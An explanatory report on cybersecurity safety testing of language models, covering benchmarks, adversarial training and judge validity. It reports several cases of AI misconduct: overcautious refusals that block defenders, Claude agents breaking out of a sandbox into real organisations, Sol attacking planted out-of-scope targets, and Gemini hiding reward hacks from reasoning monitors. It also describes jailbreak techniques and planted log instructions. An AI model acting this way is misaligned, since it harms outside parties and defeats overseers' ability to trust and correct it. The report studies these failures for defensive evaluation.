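# How the safety of language models is tested for cybersecurity work

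## What has to be shown before a model counts as safe for cyber work?

Cybersecurity safety testing examines what a language model can do to computer systems, and what it will do when asked, before many people can use it. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text, including computer code. The strongest models now do much of the work of security professionals, such as searching source code for flaws, writing small programs to prove that a flaw is real, and drafting the repair. Criminals can use all of these skills too, so a company with a new model has to decide whether to release it for security work, to whom, and with which protections.

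Developers answered this question differently during 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but judged it too good at finding software flaws for general release. In June it released a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, to the public, and made another version, Mythos 5, without Fable's strict safeguards. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the government ordered restrictions on Fable within days. By November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

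OpenAI has published its reasoning for releasing GPT-6 Astra in some detail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released the model broadly, though it at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes its case for the release. To judge the decision that such a capable model was safe enough to release, readers need to know what OpenAI meant by "safe".

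### The vocabulary of a security test

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed. For example, a website's login form might pass whatever a visitor types straight to the database. An exploit takes advantage of such a flaw, as when a line of text typed into that form makes the database return its customer records. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed.

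A model by itself only produces text. To attack or defend anything, it has to run as an agent, in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the output as text, and the model picks the next command. The software around the model in a test (its prompts, tools, memory and limits) is called the harness. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, points out that developers give their agents hacking tools but follow no common standard for doing so, which makes their results hard to compare.

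Evaluators often use two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the evaluator gives the agent a fictional scenario and hides a piece of secret text on another machine. The agent must break in and retrieve the text by any method that works. Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. The agent might have to find a way in, steal a password, move to a second machine and gain administrator rights there before it can reach its goal.

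Safeguards are the protections a developer adds around a model at release. A common one is a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers, and blocks any that look like misuse. It supplements the refusals the developer has trained into the model.

Evaluators usually switch the safeguards off when they measure capability, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If a classifier stopped an agent on all twenty tasks in a CTF test, the agent's score of zero would not show whether it had the skill to solve them, and a user who later got past the classifier might be able to use that skill. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test at three points: before any safety measures, to find the model's maximum ability; after adding safeguards, to see how much they reduce it; and again close to deployment, since late training can change the model.

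Tests differ in how many safeguards they switch off. In the runs that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, the models ran without classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. The company sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack this training too. OpenAI's published exploit scores for Astra come from the access level it reserves for approved defenders, so a member of the public with the default product would not get the same performance. A test without safeguards relies entirely on its sandbox, an isolated environment, to keep the agent away from real systems. In those Anthropic runs the isolation failed, and Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while trying to finish a CTF task.

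### Four claims under one word

A developer who calls a model safe for cyber work may be claiming that it cannot carry out a serious attack (inability), that it will not help attackers (misuse resistance), that it stays within its authorised task (staying in scope), or that it still helps defenders (usefulness to defenders). A model can easily satisfy one of these four claims but not another.

A small, weak model might agree to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) for anyone who asks, but produce code that does not run. Such a model meets the inability criterion despite failing badly on misuse resistance. Whether a model meets that criterion also depends partly on how a "serious" attack is defined. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' safety policies typically describe two thresholds. A model crosses one if it can give people with little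 expertise enough help to mount sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can run an attack from start to finish without a human. Several policies refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help without giving a number, so developers have to use their own judgement. A model that cannot carry out a fully autonomous attack might still help a novice considerably, and a test of the agent working alone would miss that. Measuring this help takes a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a security task with the model and others with a search engine or existing tools.

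Unlike the weak model, Astra can build working cyberattacks, and OpenAI does not claim otherwise. In expert-led tests, it built an attack on a hardened browser that took control of the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain in resistance to misuse, though Astra also has more capabilities that could be misused. It did not refuse the other 8.5% of requests, and OpenAI uses classifiers and account monitoring in addition to refusals.

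A model that refuses malicious users may still go beyond the scope of its task when working for someone entitled to give it instructions, so staying in scope has to be tested separately. OpenAI took very hard tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, which a model could attack instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the planted targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none.

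A model that refused every request would have a perfect record on misuse, but a hospital's security team could do nothing with it. Milder forms of this failure are common. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

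A developer can't show all four properties at once. Both attack and repair start with finding a flaw, so a model too weak to attack is also too weak for the harder defensive work. A developer who wants a useful model therefore can't rely on inability, and has to argue for release on the grounds that the model resists misuse and stays in scope. OpenAI argues this way for Astra. It names two routes to severe harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and describes protections against each.

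### Dual use

Misuse resistance is much harder to train and test because attackers often ask for the same things as defenders. For example, either might write, "Here is the source code of our file server. Find any memory errors, and write a program that shows the worst one can be exploited." An engineer at the firm that runs the server needs that program to see which flaw to fix first and, later, whether the fix worked. A thief who has obtained the same code needs it just as much, and may well claim that the server is theirs. Specialists call abilities that are useful for both attack and defense dual-use.

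The text of a request doesn't establish who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum says that malicious intent is very difficult to detect in this field, and that effective screening often has to consider context, such as the person, the type of target, and whether the help would remove a real obstacle to an attack. Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking requests or spread it over several accounts. Any rule strict enough to stop attackers will therefore also stop some engineers doing legitimate work, so a score for refusals means little without a score for false refusals, the legitimate requests that the model turned down.

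Developers have responded by considering who is asking, as well as what they ask for, when deciding what to allow. OpenAI began a pilot of this approach in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By August it had two access tiers for approved defenders under the name Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The Next Web lists conditions that include identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations, and from September individual users also needed a physical security key. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model it trained to find and validate exploitable flaws, only to authorised security researchers, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

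This makes safety depend partly on how well users are vetted. Credentials can be false, people change employers, and some insiders are themselves threats, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Small organisations may lack the staff to meet the requirements and so lose access to tools they need. Testing the model alone won't reveal these problems.

Some researchers think caution about offensive skill is itself a risk. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attacks by AI agents are inevitable and that defenders have to master the same techniques first. It proposes confining offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and distilling what they find into agents that can only defend. The argument for practice is strong, since a defender who has never seen such an attack will prepare badly for it. It is less clear whether offensive and defensive knowledge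 can be kept separate, because attackers can also use the location of a flaw until it is repaired.

### Three kinds of evidence

Developers and governments mostly draw on three kinds of evidence when they argue that a model is ready.

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on attacks found against it. It applies most directly to misuse resistance, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's higher refusal rate. Developers can also train for the other properties. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes that model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Developers still have to test a model to find out what its training achieved.

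A red-team benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests or attacks. Evaluators run the whole set against the model, and a judge (a person or another model) marks each answer. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced the harmful output. This too is mainly evidence about misuse resistance. If the set also contains requests the model should answer, evaluators can measure how often it wrongly refuses them (the false refusal rate), which gives some evidence of its usefulness to defenders. In a red-team exercise, by contrast, human experts improvise and follow up on whatever seems to work.

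Realistic sandbox tests give an agent systems it can actually break, from single CTF tasks to whole cyber ranges. They most directly test whether the agent is unable to carry out an attack. One completed attack is enough to show that it can, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it may only reflect a poor harness or too little time. If the evaluators also record everything else the agent touched, the same runs provide evidence of whether it stays in scope.

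Usefulness to defenders gets the least coverage. A security team choosing a product would want to know whether an agent is both effective at security tasks and safe to deploy, but Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, found no existing benchmark that tests both at once. The two are usually reported separately. For example, OpenAI's report on its testing of a later model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers cyber capabilities and safeguards in different chapters.

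### Construct and external validity

Researchers distinguish two ways that any of these tests can go wrong. The test may not measure the property it is said to measure (a lack of construct validity), or its result may not hold outside the test conditions (a lack of external validity).

Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate a failure of construct validity with an invented benchmark, BrokenBench, in which an agent has to find flaws in a set of programs. The agent writes a small tool to feed odd inputs to one program. The tool crashes because of its own bug, but the agent mistakes this for a crash in the program and reports a vulnerability. The automatic grader checks only that something crashed, so it awards the point even though the agent has found no flaw in the program. Refusal tests have a similar weakness. A model that refuses any prompt containing the word "exploit" would do well on a list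 of crude requests, but its score would reflect sensitivity to vocabulary more than judgement about harm.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks for exploits of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that benchmark material had got into the training data and the model was partly remembering answers. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it also discovered and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws). Memory can't easily explain those, so the second test is better evidence of skill.

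Even a perfectly graded test may not show how a model would perform in a real attack. An agent that takes over every machine in a simulated company network without cheating has shown that it can attack a network of that design. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that ranges often have no defenders, while a real company may have staff who notice the second stolen password and shut the account. A CTF task also gives the agent a definite goal, while a real intruder has to work out what is worth stealing and whether there is a way in at all. These differences make the test easier than a real attack. Others make it harder, because a criminal group can add skilled people, more computing time and months of patience to what the model does alone, so failure in the range doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. OpenAI similarly warns that its planted-target results, both Astra's clean record and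 Sol's 56%, describe behaviour under the test conditions with the cyber safeguards off, not normal production use.

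## What does adversarial training prove about a model's safety?

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks that have worked against it, often improves the model. But a developer who reports only that it trained a model against thousands of attacks has not yet shown how the model behaves now. To find out, the developer has to test the model, preferably with kinds of attack that the training did not cover. Similarly, a company that sends all its staff on a course about fraudulent emails has to send them a test email to learn how many would still click on one.

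### The training loop

Adversarial training starts with a set of harmful requests and an attacker, which was once a team of people and is now often another language model. The attacker rewrites each request to try to get the target model to answer it. A judge marks the answers, and the developer trains the target to be more likely to respond safely to the attacks that worked. The attacker then tries again with the retrained model. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for ransomware but complies with 30 of 1,000 rewordings. After training on those 30, the model might refuse them all, and the attacker would have to look for new wordings.

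Researchers write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A(x)} L(\theta, a)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A harmful request $x$ comes from a collection $D$, and $A(x)$ is the set of ways an attacker may reword it. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives a harmful answer to the reworded request $a$ and low when it gives a safe one. The attacker looks for the rewording with the highest loss (the max), $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst cases over all the requests, and the developer looks for the weights that make this average as low as possible (the min). A model that failed on one rewording in a thousand would look good on an ordinary average over rewordings but bad by this standard, because the max selects the one that works.

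Nobody can compute the maximum loss, because there are too many ways to word a request. The attacker instead tries some of them and returns the one with the highest loss, which may be lower than the true maximum but never higher. Training can therefore reduce the loss on every known attack while a worse one remains undiscovered.

A model can also easily satisfy the formula by refusing every request, which would make it useless. Developers guard against this by mixing harmless requests into the training and rewarding helpful answers to them.

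### From pictures to text and activations

Adversarial training comes from image recognition. In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a program mislabel a picture. Others began to train programs on such altered pictures, and by 2017 the min-max formula was a common way to describe this training. The formula suited pictures well because a researcher could limit how far each pixel might change, which gave $A(x)$ a clear boundary. Text has no such boundary, since a person can replace every word of a request and still ask for the same thing.

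Developers of language models have typically relied on fixed collections of attacks, many written by people. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the practice of training one language model to attack another.

Some researchers disturb the model's activations instead of changing the prompt. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. The trainer looks for a small disturbance that makes the answer as harmful as possible, then trains the model to answer safely despite it. The maximum in the formula now runs over all disturbances up to a fixed size, which restores the clear boundary that pictures had. One disturbance may also represent many prompts that nobody has written. But someone using a model over the internet can't change its activations directly, and some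 disturbances may correspond to no possible prompt. Developers therefore still have to test the model on prompts to learn whether this training helps against real users.

### A penalty that hid the fault

Google has described a case where training made a fault harder to see without removing it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the working-out it produces before it answers. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch any intention to misbehave. Bengio, Bloom and colleagues (2025) call this monitoring a unique opportunity for safety, but warn that it will miss some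 misbehaviour.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning could easily have concluded that the model was cheating less.

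This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them. The run was at most similar to adversarial training, because no attacker was searching for failures, but adversarial training carries the same risk. It rewards whatever the judge marks as safe, so a model may learn to produce harmful answers that the judge misses. Testing the model with the same judge wouldn't reveal this.

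### Attackers and defenders that train together

Two systems published in 2026 alternate between training an attacker and a defender, so that the attacks keep changing as the defender improves. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) first trains the attacker separately to write attacks, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to. It then freezes the attacker and trains the defender. The defender writes a group of answers to each attack, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. An answer is rewarded for being safe and for refusing only when the original request was harmful. After a number of steps, *MAGIC* freezes the defender and trains the attacker with the safety rewards reversed.

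Wen and colleagues also prove that the defender never gives an unsafe answer if a safe fallback, such as a refusal, is available for every prompt and the defender always gives the best possible response. This is because an unsafe answer would score worse than the fallback. The guarantee depends almost entirely on the second assumption, and Wen and colleagues say that finding such a defender exactly is generally intractable for large models and that their training only approximates it. Even in the ideal case, "safe" would mean whatever the reward counts as safe, so the defender could still give unsafe answers that the judge fails to recognize.

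AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft, also alternates between the two models. GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 0 to 1. The defender's reward is one minus the attack's score on a harmful request and a helpfulness score on a harmless one.

Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and used some of the same public test sets. The AdvGRPO figures in the table are for the defender trained against the larger of two attackers. The first three rows give attack success rates, where lower is better. The last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, where higher is better.

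| Test | Before MAGIC | After MAGIC | Before AdvGRPO | After AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 70.1% | 19.8% | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| WildGuardTest, harmful | 36.5% | 2.3% | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| DAN, harmful | 32.7% | 4.3% | 39.3% | 24.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, harmless | 94.0% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

Before training, the same model has a success rate on harmful WildJailbreak requests of 70.1% in one paper and 85.9% in the other. The teams used different judges, which may explain part of the gap. The drop within each paper is therefore more informative than a comparison of final rates between papers.

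Another weakness of MAGIC's main results is that Qwen3Guard, the model that supplied the training rewards, also judged these tests. AdvGRPO's results do not have this weakness, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used each benchmark's recommended classifier.

### Attacks the training left out

Supporters of adversarial training can reply that a model which resists unfamiliar attacks must have learned something general. One of MAGIC's other tests supports this argument.

 

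Wen and colleagues tested their defender against five automated attack methods that its training had not included, using GPT-4o as the judge instead of Qwen3Guard. The attack success rate fell for all five methods, from 43.9% to 11.3% for one but only from 75.0% to 54.7% for another. Memorising the training attacks can't explain a fall across five unfamiliar methods, so this is evidence of broader resistance.

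The same defender was still easy to beat for an attacker who could hold a conversation and try ten strategies on each harmful request. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of requests before training and 85.4% after. A developer who quoted only the fall from 36.5% to 2.3% on WildGuardTest would make the same model seem much safer.

AdvGRPO's results are uneven too. The defender almost never failed on WildGuardTest, but attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches during training, and they think this may explain why the defender struggled with less familiar attacks. Two methods meant to keep the attacks varied did not solve the problem.

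The strength of the attacker also matters, because a defender learns little from attacks it already deflects. When the researchers skipped the attacker's preparatory training, the average attack success rate on harmful WildJailbreak requests rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. Without this preparation, the results also varied widely between three runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 16.9 percentage points. Two developers could therefore follow the same recipe and get models that differ considerably in their resistance to attack, which is another reason to ask for test results as well as a description of the training.

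Even good results on unfamiliar attacks are mostly evidence of safety against attackers about as capable as those in the test. AdvGRPO's strongest attacker was trained only against GPT-4.1, yet it succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three other models. A new attacker may likewise do far better than the ones a developer had available.

### The cost to legitimate users

Training against the larger attacker raised the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that AdvGRPO's defender refused from 0.8% to 11.2%. With the smaller attacker, the defender refused only 4.4%, but it also resisted fewer attacks. Wen and colleagues found a larger trade-off when they removed the attacker and trained the defender on plain harmful requests. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell to 12.7%, compared with 19.8% for their full system. By that measure alone the simpler defender is better, but it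 answered only 49.6% of the harmless requests, while the full system answered 96.8%.

Security work makes the problem worse. Both systems reward refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, so each training request must be labeled as one or the other. Neither label is right for dual-use requests, because the model would learn either to refuse engineers or to help thieves.

Classifiers placed around the model have a similar drawback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber skills, and that its classifiers will continue to block some benign uses.

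### Instructions hidden in files and logs

Agents that do security work spend much of their time reading text that an attacker may have written, such as emails, logs and the code of suspected malware. An intruder might leave an instruction in a log file for any AI agent to report the machine as clean. If the agent follows it, an honest employee who asked for an investigation gets a false report. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

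Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't directly address instructions planted in a log, because the employee's request is harmless and the agent should carry it out. The agent has to finish the task, using the log as evidence and ignoring any commands in it. A useful test records both how often agents follow planted instructions and how often they complete the real job, since an agent that refused to open log files would score perfectly on the first measure without doing the job.

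The MAGIC and AdvGRPO results cover conversations, and Wen and colleagues leave tool use to future work. Anthropic treats tool use separately. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places prompt injection under agentic safety, apart from the chapter on safeguards and harmlessness.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it hardened its Gemini models against such attacks without much effect on normal tasks. It adds that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might still find new weaknesses, so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also recommends checking the model's inputs and outputs and setting limits in the surrounding system. For a security agent, one such limit could be that a person has to approve any firewall change, whatever the agent has read.

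### Resistance can be lost again

Many organisations adapt a finished model to their own field by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised examples). In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) tested how this affects safety. They fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and answers. The models were Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Phi 3 Mini and Qwen 2.5 7B.

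The training did improve the models' security knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 71.3% to 88.5% on 10,000 security questions. To measure safety, the researchers used an automated tool that attacked each model in ten risk categories from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks. The tool made 11 variants of an attack on each of 25 weaknesses, 275 in all, and other language models judged the responses. Scores ranged from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure).

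All seven models became less secure in every category after fine-tuning. On prompt injection, their scores fell from between 0.80 and 0.95 to between 0.15 and 0.40. Llama 3.1 8B, which started with the best score, fell from 0.95 to 0.15. Each weakness was tested with only a few attacks, but chance is unlikely to explain falls this large in all seven models.

The cause is less certain. ElZemity and colleagues deliberately included malicious material, such as malware code and phishing campaigns, alongside the benign examples. They didn't test the two kinds separately, so, as they acknowledge, their results can't show how much each contributed. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the loss may differ in current systems.

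Removing the malicious examples might not be enough. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on harmless data outside cybersecurity. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage to the model's safety, but the damage could be much greater when the examples were harmless requests that the model had at first tended to refuse. In one small experiment, Llama 3.1 8B complied with between 5% and 69% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, depending on how the researchers had worded the harmless examples.

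Security teams probably have a lot of data of this kind, since their everyday requests for exploits and malware analysis resemble the requests that models learn to refuse. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its incident reports would therefore need to repeat the attack tests on the fine-tuned version, even if the original did well on them.

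## What do general red-team benchmarks test, and what do they miss in cyber work?

To test how well a model resists misuse, developers often start with a general red-team benchmark. Its requests range from hate speech to chemical weapons, and cybercrime is usually one subject among many. A low attack success rate is useful evidence that the model refuses openly harmful requests. It is much weaker evidence about cyber work, where an attack takes many steps, code has to run, and honest engineers ask for the same things as criminals.

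### Inside HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* as a standard test because earlier papers had used at least nine set-ups that nobody could compare. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and used the summary as a guide while writing 510 harmful requests by hand. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 include an image.

The requests fall into seven categories, one of which is cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion, covering hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 400 text requests. A model's overall score therefore depends mostly on subjects other than cybersecurity, so a reader interested in cyber misuse needs the score for the cybercrime category.

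An attack method turns each request into one or more test cases. The simplest method sends the request unchanged. Others put it into a jailbreak template that people have shared online, have a second model rephrase it repeatedly, or add a string of odd characters that a program has chosen to make the target more likely to comply. The target model then writes an answer of up to 512 tokens (word fragments), and a judge marks it 1 if it exhibits the harmful behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these marks:

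$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the requested behaviour, $x_i$ is one of the $N$ test cases for it, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and $c$ is the judge's mark. If a method produces 20 test cases for one request and the judge marks three answers as harmful, the rate for that request is 15%. Researchers average these rates across requests to get a score for the model.

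Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. At least one attack worked on each model, but none worked well on all of them. The models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still build on the study's design.

### AdvBench and StrongREJECT

AdvBench, an older set of 500 harmful instructions, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). By its definition, an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out an instruction. In practice, a program counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrases. When Mazeika and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the set, 58 distinct behaviours remained.

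StrongREJECT grades how useful an answer would be to the person asking. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, chose requests that a model can satisfy only with specific harmful information. The judge decides whether the model refused ($r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise) and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is ($s$) and how convincing it is ($c$). The score is

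$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or about 0.63. An answer that avoids refusing but contains nothing of use gets 1 for each and scores 0, although AdvBench's phrase search would count it as a full success.

Souly and colleagues found that earlier methods of judging jailbreaks greatly overstated how well they worked, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. This matters particularly in cybersecurity, because an exploit with one wrong memory address may do nothing.

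### How much depends on the judge

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers assigns a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, judges the answers using StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives the success rates of three of the attacks, each over 150 cases (50 requests to each of three models).

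| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Setting the request in a science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Rewording the request persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Of the eight attacks, translation was the most successful by keyword matching and the least successful under StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help a criminal.

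The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier counted the translation attack as successful far more often than the StrongREJECT judge did, but it never counted the story attack as successful. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the individual answers, so they can't tell how often each judge was wrong.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 13B to serve as HarmBench's judge. Its classifications matched human labels 93% of the time on average, compared with 70% for AdvBench's phrase search. They also tested the judges on harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request. The phrase search classified only 28% of these correctly, because it counts any text without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

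HarmBench's results can mislead readers about cyber risk even if its judge always agrees with people, because its rules count a clear attempt as a success. If someone asks for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a person types, an answer with faulty code still counts. This rule usefully separates a model's willingness to do harm from its skill. But it means that a 20% success rate shows how often the model attempted the task, not how often an attacker would get a working tool. Evaluators would have to run the code to measure that, as they do in tests of hacking ability. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) reports how often models complied with its 100 cyber prompts separately from how accurate the answers were.

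Judges can also miss harmful code. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, note that most data for training content-safety judges contains few, if any, examples of malware or data theft. They expect judges trained on this data to detect both poorly. The attack success rate on cyber requests might therefore be low partly because the judge was trained to detect content such as insults and threats, and missed harmful code.

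### When two success rates can be compared

A model with a reported attack success rate of 5% is not necessarily safer than another developer's model with a reported rate of 12%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions drawn from such comparisons are unfounded, and describes two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. First, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. In medicine, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would fail the first condition, even if doctors had measured both accurately.

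They found this kind of mismatch in a 2023 paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack got 392 answers to each request and was counted as successful if the best one was harmful, while the rival got a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts ($1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$). The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show that the new attack is better.

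Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high, they got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing the number of attempts and how one of the attacks searched. That attack, which rewrites the request, beat the story attack by 64% to 32% before the changes and lost by 16% to 66% after them. A developer that tries each cyber jailbreak once will tend to report a lower success rate than one that tries it fifty times, even if their models are equally resistant.

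A rate may also be an invalid measurement because the requests aren't harmful. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited.

Errors by the judge are harder to spot. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that researchers can expect to observe is

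$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. Take two models with the same true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. For one model, the judge recognises 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly counts 16% of the harmless ones, so the expected score is 46%. For the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the expected score is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

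This can happen in practice. Other researchers had noticed that their judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking and reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each kind of attack. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden the problem in the example above.

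### What a written request leaves out

An attack usually takes many small steps, so an intruder rarely needs any one answer that is clearly harmful. A benchmark prompt to write ransomware can test whether a model refuses an openly harmful request, but not whether it would stop many commands into a task that began innocently.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 68% rely on isolated exchanges of one request and one answer, and that 81% cover only risks the designers had defined in advance, so those benchmarks can't reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to include. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

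In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. By this measure, a clumsy phishing email and a program that spreads through a hospital's network each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench in particular for combining very different harms into one success rate.

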